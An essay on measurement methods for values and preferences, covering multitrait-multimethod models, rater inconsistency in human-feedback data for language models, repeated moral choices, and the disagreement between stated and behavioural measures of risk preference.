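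The results also depend on which method is the reference, as *Convergent and Discriminant Validities of SCBE-30 Questionnaire* notes in a study where mothers, fathers and teachers rated the same children. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, advise choosing the method that theory identifies as most valid, such as an intelligence test rather than people's ratings of their own IQ. Without such a theory, researchers usually choose the most distinctive method. Values have no agreed standard comparable to the intelligence test. Researchers can take Marta's driving as the reference and treat her ranking as a departure from it, or do the reverse, but the model cannot show which choice is right.

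Geiser and his coauthors recommend the reference-method model when methods differ in kind, as choices and rankings do. A different model suits methods drawn at random from a pool of equivalent methods, such as students who rate the same professor. This model gives each rater a method factor but requires all raters to have the same loadings and intercepts.

Marsh and colleagues' latent version of the Campbell and Fiske criteria gives each combination of trait and method its own latent variable, measured by several questions, and uses no method factors. They tried it on 18,047 eighth-graders, using five traits, such as self-concept and achievement, and five school subjects in place of methods. The average correlation for the same trait across subjects was .43. This was .28 higher than the average correlation between different traits in different subjects, but only .04 higher than that between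 different traits in the same subject. Each comparison can be tested for significance, but the method does not divide a score into value and method, so the reader still has to judge how much of a correlation comes from each.

### Why some models fail, and what they need

A model cannot estimate more quantities than there are variances and covariances among its measures. Measuring three values with two methods gives six measures, which have 21 variances and covariances. The correlated-methods model has 22 quantities to estimate: 12 loadings, 6 error variances, 3 correlations between values and 1 between methods. With three methods, it has 33 quantities to estimate from 45 variances and covariances. *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) gives two measures of each of three phenomena as the minimum for estimating measurement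 error, but with so few measures the correlated-methods model needs at least one extra restriction.

Even with enough data points, an analyst may be unable to separate value variance from method variance, because the data points may carry the same information. Suppose the shares in the worked example were reversed, with 25% value variance and 36% method variance, and the values were uncorrelated while the methods correlated at 0.3. The same value across methods would then correlate at 0.358, different values within a method at 0.36, and different values across methods at 0.108. No realistic sample would be large enough to distinguish these from the original 0.36, 0.358 and 0.108. Adding more values or methods would not help as long as every measure had the same loadings. The analyst needs loadings that differ from measure to measure, and a sample large enough to estimate those differences.

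When many solutions fit almost equally well, the program may fail to find a stable one, or it may return an impossible one. For example, loadings of 0.9 on the value and 0.6 on the method would together account for 117% of the variance (0.81 + 0.36), leaving an error variance of −0.17.

Fan measured how often this happens by generating 129,600 samples from the correlated-methods model, so the model was correct for every sample. The table gives the percentage of samples in which the program converged on a solution without impossible values. The last column is for David Rindskopf's 1984 version of the model, which prevents negative error variances.

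| Design | People | Correlated methods | Correlated errors | Rindskopf's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 traits, 3 methods | 100 | 2% | 43% | 49% |
| 3 traits, 3 methods | 1,000 | 14% | 83% | 69% |
| 5 traits, 3 methods | 1,000 | 47% | 75% | 73% |
| 3 traits, 5 methods | 1,000 | 61% | 96% | 87% |
| 5 traits, 5 methods | 100 | 14% | 75% | 42% |
| 5 traits, 5 methods | 1,000 | 73% | 99% | 85% |

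With three traits, the correlated-methods model thus needs around 1,000 people and five methods to work more than half the time. The median study in the literature review that guided Fan's simulation had 183 people, four traits and three methods. Studies of values will rarely have five methods because there are only four broad kinds of method, though two different choice tasks could count as separate methods.

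In Fan's study of 266 published matrices, the correlated-methods model gave usable solutions for 23%, the correlated-errors model for 79% and Rindskopf's version for 84%. These rates somewhat overstate how often the models work, because Fan kept only matrices for which at least one of the three did. Fan recommends Rindskopf's version, but an earlier simulation study by Dillon, Kumar and Mulani warned that such versions may return an error variance of zero with a large standard error, which leaves the solution admissible but uninformative.

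Good fit does not show that the model is right. With 1,000 simulated people, 98% of the usable solutions from the correlated-errors model met the usual standards for good fit, although it was the wrong model. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart also found in simulations that fit criteria often missed a misspecified model. They examined another failure that is easier to overlook, in which one method factor "collapses" because its loadings or variance are indistinguishable from zero. The meaning of the value factor then changes. In a study of quality of life, researchers dropped a collapsed factor for mental health, and the factor they had intended to represent general quality of life became a mental-health factor. Similarly, if the factor for choices collapsed in a study of benevolence, the benevolence factor would come to represent benevolence as measured by choices, and chance features of the data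 would have determined the reference method.

Several indicators per combination make estimation easier. For choices, an analyst could split the job offers into three sets and fit the weights separately in each. Fan cites a study of assessment centers, where employers observe candidates in several exercises. In that study, adding indicators allowed the correlated-methods model to produce usable solutions.

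### When raters mean different things by "helpful"

All of these models assume that a measure works the same way for everyone who takes it, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this assumption may fail in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate or compare a language model's responses and developers train the model to produce what raters prefer. Raters often judge how "helpful" a response is, but one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable.

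Raters might score how helpful two responses are to someone who has just received a diagnosis. One response explains the treatments clearly but coldly, and the other is comforting but vague. Raters who read "helpful" as informative give them 8 and 4 out of 10, and raters who read it as supportive give them 4 and 8. If 60% of the raters are in the first group, the averages are 6.4 and 5.6, and the factual response scores higher. If 40% are, the comforting one scores higher by the same margin. Which response the developers conclude is more helpful therefore depends on how many raters happened to read the word each way.

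Asking the same raters again would not reveal that they read "helpful" differently, because each applies their own reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point about consistency checks in general. Their experiments compare raters' answers to identical or similar items, so they do not measure how common these different readings are.

A test of invariance needs several questions about the same construct and at least two groups of raters. Suppose that raters in two countries score many responses for correctness, warmth and practicality, and that an analyst models each score as

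score = intercept + loading × helpfulness + error.

The analyst then requires more and more of the model to be the same in both countries, and checks at each step whether it fits noticeably worse. Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014), in *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*, list four levels:

- Configural invariance requires the same questions to belong to the same factors. It fails if warmth is part of helpfulness in one country and a separate factor in the other.
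- Weak invariance adds equal loadings. It fails if a given difference in helpfulness goes with a large difference in warmth scores in one country and a small one in the other.
- Strong invariance adds equal intercepts. It fails if raters in one country give lower warmth scores to responses that they consider equally helpful overall.
- Strict invariance adds equal error variances.

Comparing average levels between groups requires strong invariance, since otherwise a difference in averages may only reflect one group's stricter use of the scale. Marsh and colleagues' questionnaire passed even the strict invariance test among students from Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. The main fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by less than .003 between steps. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend testing for differential item functioning, which means checking whether people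 with the same overall standing answer a question differently depending on their group.

These tests can miss the problem if the analyst compares the wrong groups. If each reading of "helpful" is as common in one country as in the other, the countries will look alike, but the average will still mix two constructs. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore suggest also interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria.

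Developers should rewrite a question that raters read differently, but may personalize the system if raters want different things. These cases are hard to separate with a word like "helpful". Someone may read it as "supportive" because they value support most in a response. Asking raters separately how informative and how supportive each response is, and then which response they would rather receive, would at least keep the meaning of the word apart from the preference.

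Geiser, Burns and Servera apply the same four steps to methods instead of groups, for example when parents and teachers fill in the same questionnaire about a child. Different intercepts might then mean that teachers are more lenient, which a correlation cannot show. But the methods need comparable questions and scales. Choices and rankings have neither, so researchers can test each for invariance across groups of people, but not against each other. For choices, an obvious threat is that β differs between the groups, which would inflate one group's weights as it did Ben's.

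## Whether a person gives the same answer twice

If Marta ranked sustainability first in March and saving time first in June, that inconsistency would be enough to explain why her ranking doesn't match her driving, without appealing to differences between the methods. Analysts therefore check that a measure gives repeatable results before they compare it with another, because noise lowers the highest correlation the two can reach.

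A person may change an answer because she never had a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated, which suggests that many of them had no opinion to report. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to the ratings that train language models, distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, describing the same treatment as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate" leads people to different choices. A constructed preference may be real at the time, but another wording or another day can produce a different one. A person may also change an answer because she clicked without reading or because she changed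 her mind.

Even someone with fixed values will sometimes switch answers when two options are close. The driver who slightly preferred the highway had constant weights and took it about 55% of the time at β = 1, so she would give the same answer twice only about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505).

When a person's answer changes, an analyst should discard both answers if the person had no real opinion (a non-attitude), average many answers if the choice was close, and use the new answer if the person changed their mind. But the analyst can't tell which of these happened from one changed answer.

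### Repeated kidney decisions

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five.

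The repeated scenarios differed in difficulty. In one of the easier ones, patient A would gain 15 years and patient B only 10, but everything else favored B, who had two children, no criminal record and six more years on the waiting list. In the hardest ones, each patient was ahead on four features. For each scenario, Keswani and colleagues compared each person's answers with the answer that person gave more often. On average, 6–20% of answers differed from it, with the lowest rates in the easier scenarios.

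These percentages reflect more inconsistency than they seem to. The more frequent answer is known only after all the answers are in, so even someone who flipped a coin each time would match it more than half the time. Over the six to ten presentations in this study, a coin flipper would go against it in only about 34–38% of answers on average. A rate of 20% is more than half of what guessing would produce.

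People changed their answers more often when their own fitted weights made the two patients nearly equal, and when they took more features into account. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise. More switching on close choices doesn't establish this on its own, however, because the choice model predicts it even if a person's weights and level of randomness never change.

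The models fitted to each person's answers, one per session, give better evidence of change. Each pair of models predicted the same 10,000 random comparisons, and their agreement beyond chance was measured. Two models would disagree somewhat even if the person had not changed, since each rests on only 60 answers. But this error should not grow with the time between sessions, and the disagreement did, so some of the drift was real. It was small, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and elapsed time.

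Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and of their models. Relative to the median, 147 people were stable on both measures and 153 on neither. Another 49 had stable answers but shifting models, and 55 had stable models but shifting answers. Both groups with stable answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taken shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should learn from their earlier answers in the first case and from their later ones in the second. The recorded choices fit both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

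The error rate of personal models on held-out answers was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would not repeat. For the unstable group, errors also became more frequent with time after training, at least for models trained on three of the first four sessions.

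Participants who completed all five sessions also reported how they had decided. They scored each feature's influence from −3 to 3, ranked the features, and could describe their strategy in words. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with each feature's importance in the fitted models. The scores differed most from the models among people with stable answers, who based their choices on few features but reported that more features mattered. So a person may decide in much the same way every time and still describe it inaccurately. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05) and did not appear in the rankings or the descriptions. The scoring scale may even have produced the difference, since someone who gives one feature a 3 and each of the other seven a 1 has assigned the first only 30% of the total, even if it determined nearly every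 choice.

### Changes that follow an event

Another way to separate a change of mind from noise is to measure preferences before and after an event that might change them. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same preferences again.

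The main analysis covers 470 events that had happened or were underway. After 17.5% of these events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. The share is 46% with a two-point threshold and 70% with a one-point threshold.

It is unclear how much of this movement the events caused. The calculation leaves out events that participants delayed or canceled, which are the obvious comparison. If, for example, ratings also shifted this much after 12% of canceled events, only about 5.5 of the 17.5 percentage points could be due to the experience itself, and the rest would be ordinary fluctuation. Li and colleagues recorded which events did not take place, so their data could be used to check this. The participants were also unusual, since 87% of them worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

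### Ratings of chatbot replies and harmful requests

Kidney allocation was unfamiliar to most participants, so some wavering is to be expected. People are also inconsistent when they judge a chatbot's replies, which seems easier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of 29 where their first preference had been slight. The researchers therefore tested their models only on cases where someone had called one reply "much better".

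Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two larger datasets that were not designed to measure it. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies on a slider. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from 100 people of how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores how similar two prompts are, with 1 meaning identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's scores for two similar prompts, or for the replies to them, differed by at least 15 points.

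| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Required similarity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These rates probably overstate how inconsistent people were. In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 flagged pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. A person who scores one reply 80 and a different reply 50 has not contradicted herself. The same problem may explain why the median rater's rate is so much higher than the overall rate. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 43,933 PRISM pairs and found 55% of them inconsistent. Comparisons between different replies to one prompt could account for most of those pairs, because participants rated up to four replies to each opening prompt, which makes up to six pairs in each of the 8,011 conversations.

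The PluriHarms figure rests on only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the prompts differ in substance. For example, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asks the same about teenagers. Ghafouri and colleagues judged which prompt in each of these four pairs was more harmful, and in about 106 cases raters also scored that prompt as more harmful, by more than 15 points. These cases evidently count among the 240 inconsistencies, even though the raters drew the distinction the researchers expected.

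The three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent are a fairer test. In those pairs, 29% of the differences exceeded 15 points and 17% exceeded 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, but it is hard to see how one of these requests could be as harmful as possible and the other harmless.

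Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences in scores. This is a weak justification because, if differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation however careful the raters are. A limit of 15 points needs a different justification, such as that a change of this size would alter what a model learns. The rates also depend heavily on the limit. When Ghafouri and colleagues applied a limit of two standard deviations of each rater's own differences to a wider set of pairs, the rate fell from 54% to 21% in PRISM and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms.

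### Sorting 44 cases by cause

To explain the inconsistencies, Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One person rated a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This counted as a non-attitude because no plausible preference about a greeting would vary so much. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. This counted as a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced or evasive. The artifacts included one person's scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the user's message. The genuine preference concerned a chatbot's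 agreement with a political statement about insurrection, which was scored at 63 and 85.

The classification shows that all four explanations are plausible, but it is poor evidence of how common each is. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that their categories capture something real, but it follows largely from their coding scheme, in which one criterion is whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores, and that they cannot estimate how common either is because they examined only inconsistent cases. They do not discuss another possible explanation, that a reply's score depends on the replies shown with it. PRISM participants often saw several replies at once,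 and a greeting that seems fine on its own may get a low score beside a livelier one.

### How harm labels flipped

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency this time, they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, then divided how much each person's ratings varied within a theme by how much randomly chosen ratings from the same person varied. They then simulated majority votes by five raters, drawn either from everyone or from the more consistent half (those with lower ratios), and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful".

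This ratio does not measure whether a person gives the same answer twice, because Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately included requests of very different severity. A rater who judges each request on its details will give quite different ratings within a theme, and so will look less consistent than one who gives 90 to everything about children.

The percentage is hard to reproduce. An appendix reports that the labels of 17 prompts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen prompts would be 11% of 150. The two counts total 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both comparisons, but the description of the simulation gives no denominator.

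The raters in the more consistent half also gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half therefore removes the more permissive raters, and perhaps a real difference in values. It would also raise the overall average by about half of those 13 points. Even a modest shift can flip many labels in this dataset, because 84% of the prompts were written to have intermediate levels of harm. Removing a random half of the raters would probably flip some labels too, but Ghafouri and colleagues report no such comparison. They say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way would improve a trained model.

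### Careless raters and averages

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several objections to their view, including that raters were simply careless. They reply that people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and that the inconsistencies depended on the content and wording of the prompts.

Another objection is that individual errors cancel out in large samples, and some evidence supports it. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot replies. The researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the preferences in each. The halves agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.98. But each person's answers could still be very noisy. If only 10% of the variance in a single person's ratings reflected what the group has in common, the average of 300 people's ratings would still have a reliability of 0.97, by the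 standard formula for averages.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that many people share, though. Across 91 raters, the first reactor prompt had a mean harm rating of 80 and the second a mean of 65. If the two requests are equivalent, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and adding raters would only have measured that effect more precisely.

### Stable principles and unstable ratings

People's general statements about what they want seem much more stable. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the PRISM participants back after about 22 months, and 530 of the original 1,500 took part. In 2023 they had written instructions for how an AI model should behave. When shown this text again, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. Meanwhile, the share who used language models every day had grown from 5% to 32%.

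Ratings and rankings in the same study were less consistent, even within a single sitting. Participants talked to four models, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and also ranked the models. The highest-rated model also ranked first in 69% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The 69% is not directly comparable with the figure for agreement with the text, because agreeing with a text is easier than picking the same favorite out of four. Still, the difference is large, given that participants rated and ranked the models minutes apart, while their answers about the text were almost two years apart.

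One reason people change their answers is that a principle doesn't specify exactly how to apply it. Suppose a rater believes an assistant should be honest and kind, and on average gives both qualities equal weight. On a given day, her weight on honesty may be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on what she has just read or how her morning went, and the rest goes to kindness. A blunt reply scores 90 for honesty and 20 for kindness. She rates it 69 when her weight on honesty is 0.7 (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20) and 41 when it is 0.3. A reply that scores 80 for honesty and 75 for kindness gets 78.5 and 76.5. She would endorse her principle on both days, and her rating would change noticeably only for the reply that is much more honest than kind. In the kidney decisions, people also switched more often when features favored different patients.

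The way Kirk and colleagues asked the question may also have raised agreement. A participant who sees her own words has a reason to stand by them, and agreeing takes less effort than composing a new answer. Many of the instructions were also so general that most people would accept them, whoever had written them. Participants often asked for facts, honesty, politeness or a lack of bias. The 92% would be stronger evidence if participants had also read a stranger's instructions and endorsed them less often.

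Participants' later edits suggest somewhat less stability. When Kirk and colleagues invited returning participants to edit their earlier instructions to reflect their current preferences, 47% made changes, which averaged 121 characters. Some people only corrected spelling or grammar, while others qualified a rule, added a limit or replaced an instruction. Across the whole sample, however, the topics people mentioned hardly changed. Of 20 groups of topics, only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants. A stricter test would have people write new instructions without seeing the old ones, then check whether each person's two texts resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. People who did not return could also have changed more than those who did.

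### Stable biases

Repeating a question reveals only errors that vary between occasions. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will still give the same answers on a retest. In the *PRISM-X* study, each additional 100 characters in a model's first reply multiplied by 1.57 the odds that a participant would choose it. Someone who picks the longer reply out of habit will make the same choice next week, whether or not that reply serves them better.

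A bias can look like stability, depending on the study's design. Suppose a participant in the kidney study had always clicked on the left-hand patient without considering either one. Because Keswani and colleagues shuffled the patients' positions, this person would have appeared to be guessing. If they had kept the positions fixed, the same person would have been perfectly consistent on all six repeated scenarios.

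## Choices against stated preferences: the case of risk

Measuring the same thing in a different way can expose a stable bias that repeating a question cannot. Researchers have compared choices with stated preferences most thoroughly for risk preference, a person's willingness to take risks. Economists use it to explain investment and insurance, psychologists use it to explain smoking and dangerous sports, and financial companies often ask clients about it to meet legal requirements when they sell investments. Risk preference also suits the test unusually well, because an experimenter can offer someone a lottery with exact probabilities and real payouts, and can also ask her in one sentence whether she likes taking risks. If choices and statements measure the same thing, the two measures should agree here.

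### Three families of measure

Propensity measures record how willing people say they are to take risks, either in general or in an area such as health or driving. These answers are stated preferences.

Frequency measures are also self-reports, but they cover how often people do specific risky things, such as how many cigarettes they smoke a day. They partly reflect opportunity, because someone without a car cannot drive dangerously.

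Behavioral tasks give every participant the same opportunity to take risks. Participants may choose between lotteries, or inflate a simulated balloon, earning more with each pump but nothing if it bursts. Many economists prefer tasks that pay real money, because people lose no money by misreporting their preferences.

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared all three families of measures in the same people. In a day of testing in Basel or Berlin, 1,507 participants aged 20 to 36 each completed 39 measures: 22 of propensity, 8 of frequency and 9 from behavioral tasks, most of which paid money. Frey and colleagues removed the effects of age, sex and test center before calculating the correlations. Young men tend to take more risks, which could otherwise make unrelated measures appear to agree.

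The behavioral tasks had an average correlation of only 0.06 with the propensity measures and 0.08 with one another. Frey and colleagues also ranked all participants from most to least risk-taking on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. If the tasks had agreed, some people would have averaged near the top and others near the bottom. Instead, the averages for the tasks were almost what random rankings would produce.

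Frey and colleagues then fitted a model with one general factor, which could affect every measure, and seven specific factors for areas such as health, recreation and traffic. The model explained 31% of the variance in the measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. This factor explained much of the variance in several propensity and frequency measures but little or none in the behavioral tasks. Of those tasks, only choices among lotteries had a specific factor. When the researchers kept only the 13 measures with the strongest loadings, no behavioral task was left.

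They call the general factor risk preference. However, 30 of the 39 measures were self-reports, so the selection favored a factor that represents whatever self-reports have in common. Scores on the factor correlated at 0.85 between two sessions six months apart in a subsample of 109 people. Either a stable appetite for risk or a stable self-image would explain this correlation.

### The same gap in 57 samples

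One study of young adults in two cities might be unusual. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) gathered data on 358 measures from 33 longitudinal panels, which survey the same people repeatedly. The panels covered 57 samples and 579,114 respondents. To assess how well the measures agreed, they analyzed 65,432 correlations from 28 of the panels. They estimated reliability with a model that separates random error from real change over time.

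| | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeatability** | | |
| Propensity | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Frequency | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Behavioral | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| **Average correlation within a family** | | |
| Propensity | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Behavioral | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| **Average correlation between families** | | |
| Propensity and frequency | 0.13 | around 0.1 or lower |
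| Propensity and behavioral | 0.06 | around 0.1 or lower |
| Frequency and behavioral | 0.03 | around 0.1 or lower |

The repeatability figures are not strictly comparable. Frey and colleagues report correlations over six months, which also reflect any real change in that time, while Bagaïni and colleagues report reliabilities.

The families also cover different parts of life. Bagaïni and colleagues sorted the measures into 14 domains, and the behavioral tasks covered only four, all related to money: investment, gambling, insurance and occupation. Measures of the same domain tended to agree more. Even so, the results were similar when they treated all the behavioral tasks as belonging to a single financial domain.

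### How much noise explains

Reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 limit the observed correlation to √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39, by the attenuation formula. If propensity measures and behavioral tasks measured the same thing, their correlation should be close to that limit. The observed correlation is around 0.1 or lower, which rises to about 0.26 at most after correcting for unreliability. Noise therefore lowers the correlation, but it cannot account for most of the gap between the two kinds of measure.

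Unreliability explains even less of the weak correlation between propensity and frequency measures. Their reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.60 allow a correlation of up to about 0.60, but the observed correlation is again around 0.1 or lower.

Noise matters more among the behavioral tasks. In the meta-analysis, these tasks correlate at 0.20 and the ceiling is 0.25, so the corrected correlation is about 0.80. The same calculation with the averages from Frey and colleagues gives 0.17. A likely reason for the difference is that the tasks in the panels were mostly variations on monetary gambles and investments, whereas those in Basel and Berlin ranged from lotteries to balloons and traffic videos. Both corrected figures are rough because the formula is meant for individual pairs of measures, not averages.

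Bagaïni and colleagues also argue against noise as the explanation because reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the true correlation between two measures is 0.2. If both have a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation will be 0.05, and if both have a reliability of 0.60, it will be 0.12. Noise removes 75% of the correlation in the first case and 40% in the second, but the observed correlations differ by only 0.07. The average correlations for different combinations of family and domain ranged from about −0.2 to 0.8, so a difference of this size would add little to the variation.

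In *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) tested the noise explanation more directly. They gave 4,282 Dutch adults four tasks with real payments and four questions about their willingness to take risks in general and in health, finances and career. They had more than one measurement for each method, so they could use one measurement to correct for the error in another. The ranges below cover all pairs of methods.

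| Correlation between | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | .20 to .45 | .30 to .88 |
| Two questions | .35 to .62 | .53 to .94 |
| A task and a question | .09 to .26 | .11 to .39 |

After correcting for noise, some pairs of tasks agree almost completely, as do some pairs of questions, but no task comes close to agreeing with any question. However, if a participant misunderstood the instructions in the same way each time, the corrected estimate of her preference would still include the effect of that misunderstanding.

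### Other explanations for the gap

Bagaïni and colleagues consider several other explanations, but none fits the whole pattern. People often fail to act on their attitudes, which could explain why propensity measures disagree with the other two families, but not why frequency measures and behavioral tasks, which both concern what people do, disagree with each other. Differences in opportunity, or an addiction, can distort frequency measures, but they cannot explain why behavioral tasks disagree with propensity measures.

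Laboratory tasks may also be "strong" situations, so tightly structured that they override individual tendencies. In that case, participants should differ less in the tasks than in the questionnaires. Frey and colleagues found that they differed about equally, with standard deviations averaging 30% of the mean for the tasks and 32% for propensity measures. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, because some of the spread in the tasks is random error and the percentages depend on where each scale has its zero.

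The stakes may also be too small to matter. In Basel and Berlin, participants could at most double or lose a bonus of 15 francs or 10 euros. Bokern and colleagues offered more, paying one participant in five an average of €77, and up to €186, for a randomly selected decision. Their tasks still agreed poorly with the questions. But people risk far more when they leave a job or buy a house, so agreement might still be better at large stakes.

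A more promising explanation is that the measures differ in breadth. A question about general willingness to take risks covers years of experience, while a lottery task covers a few minutes, and a person who is bold on the whole may be cautious in any particular situation. Combining a larger number of similar tasks may not be enough to solve this, because the factor that Frey and colleagues extracted from several lottery tasks was not much more repeatable than the tasks themselves.

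### Arithmetic that looks like courage

Behavioral tasks can also measure something other than risk preference. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) gives an example with two lotteries, each with two equally likely outcomes. Lottery A pays $85 or $20, and lottery B pays $60 or $40. A is riskier, because its outcomes are further apart, but it also has the higher expected value, $52.50 against $50. Someone who chooses by expected value will pick A and appear risk-seeking. If A instead pays $80 or $20 and B pays $65 or $40, the expected values are $50 and $52.50. The same person will now pick B and appear risk-averse, although she is deciding in the same way.

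Real tasks differ in the same way. In the balloon task, people who pumped more also tended to earn more. In the Columbia Card Task, participants decide how many cards to turn over from a mix of winning and losing cards. In the version Frey and colleagues used, taking less risk gave a higher expected value. People who are good with numbers should therefore look bold in the balloon task and cautious in the card task.

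Olschewski and colleagues checked this in the data of Frey and colleagues and in a second dataset of 522 people. Numeracy, measured only in the first dataset, had an average correlation of 0.01 with risk-taking in the behavioral tasks, but the correlation varied widely between tasks. As expected, people with better working memory, a similar ability, took more risk in the balloon task and less in the card task. Numeracy also correlated at 0.15 with how consistently people chose the option with the higher expected value. Two smaller studies support this. In *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses*, numeracy had no significant correlation with people's risk premiums, a measure of how far they avoid risk, but it correlated with their use of expected value at 0.27 for gains and 0.23 for losses.

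In *Attentional dynamics of evidence accumulation explain why more numerate people make better decisions under risk*, the 80 participants chose the option with the higher expected value 95% of the time when it was the safer one, but only 48% of the time when it was the riskier one. The more numerate participants chose the higher-value option more often overall. Since participants almost always chose it when it was safer, most of the more numerate participants' advantage probably came from choosing it when it was riskier. A researcher who counted only risky choices could easily mistake this for an appetite for risk.

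This is a failure of discriminant validity, but numeracy probably has too weak an influence to explain the whole gap. If numeracy correlated at 0.15 with risk-taking in one task and −0.15 in another, it would lower the correlation between the tasks by only about 0.02 (0.15 × 0.15). Maximizing expected value could distort the scores more, since some people may use this strategy without being especially numerate. Olschewski and colleagues suggest that experimenters systematically vary whether a task rewards risk, which would help to separate this strategy from risk preference.

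### When choosing and pricing disagree

Two methods can also disagree when both use real money and the same lotteries. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports the best-known case. Participants chose between a P bet, which offered a high probability of winning, and a $ bet, which offered a larger prize. Later they put a price on each bet separately. For instance, the P bet might offer a 90% chance of $10 and the $ bet a 15% chance of $60, both with an expected value of $9. Participants who chose the P bet often put a higher price on the $ bet.

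Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to a difference between how people price bets and how they choose between them. When setting a price, people start from the amount to be won and adjust it downward for the odds. They usually adjust too little, so the $60 prize raises the price they set. Choosing has no such starting point, so the prize matters less. *Response-induced reversals of preference in gambling*, a later paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic, reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so the effect is not limited to students in a laboratory. The reversals occurred for bets with negative as well as positive expected values.

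Reversals are a different problem from low correlations. If pricing raised everyone's valuation of the $ bet by $4, the correlation between the two methods would not change, but the order of the two bets could reverse for many individuals. A system deciding for one of these people would then get opposite answers from her prices and her choices. She might withdraw one of the answers if she saw the conflict, but that reflective judgment would be another method.

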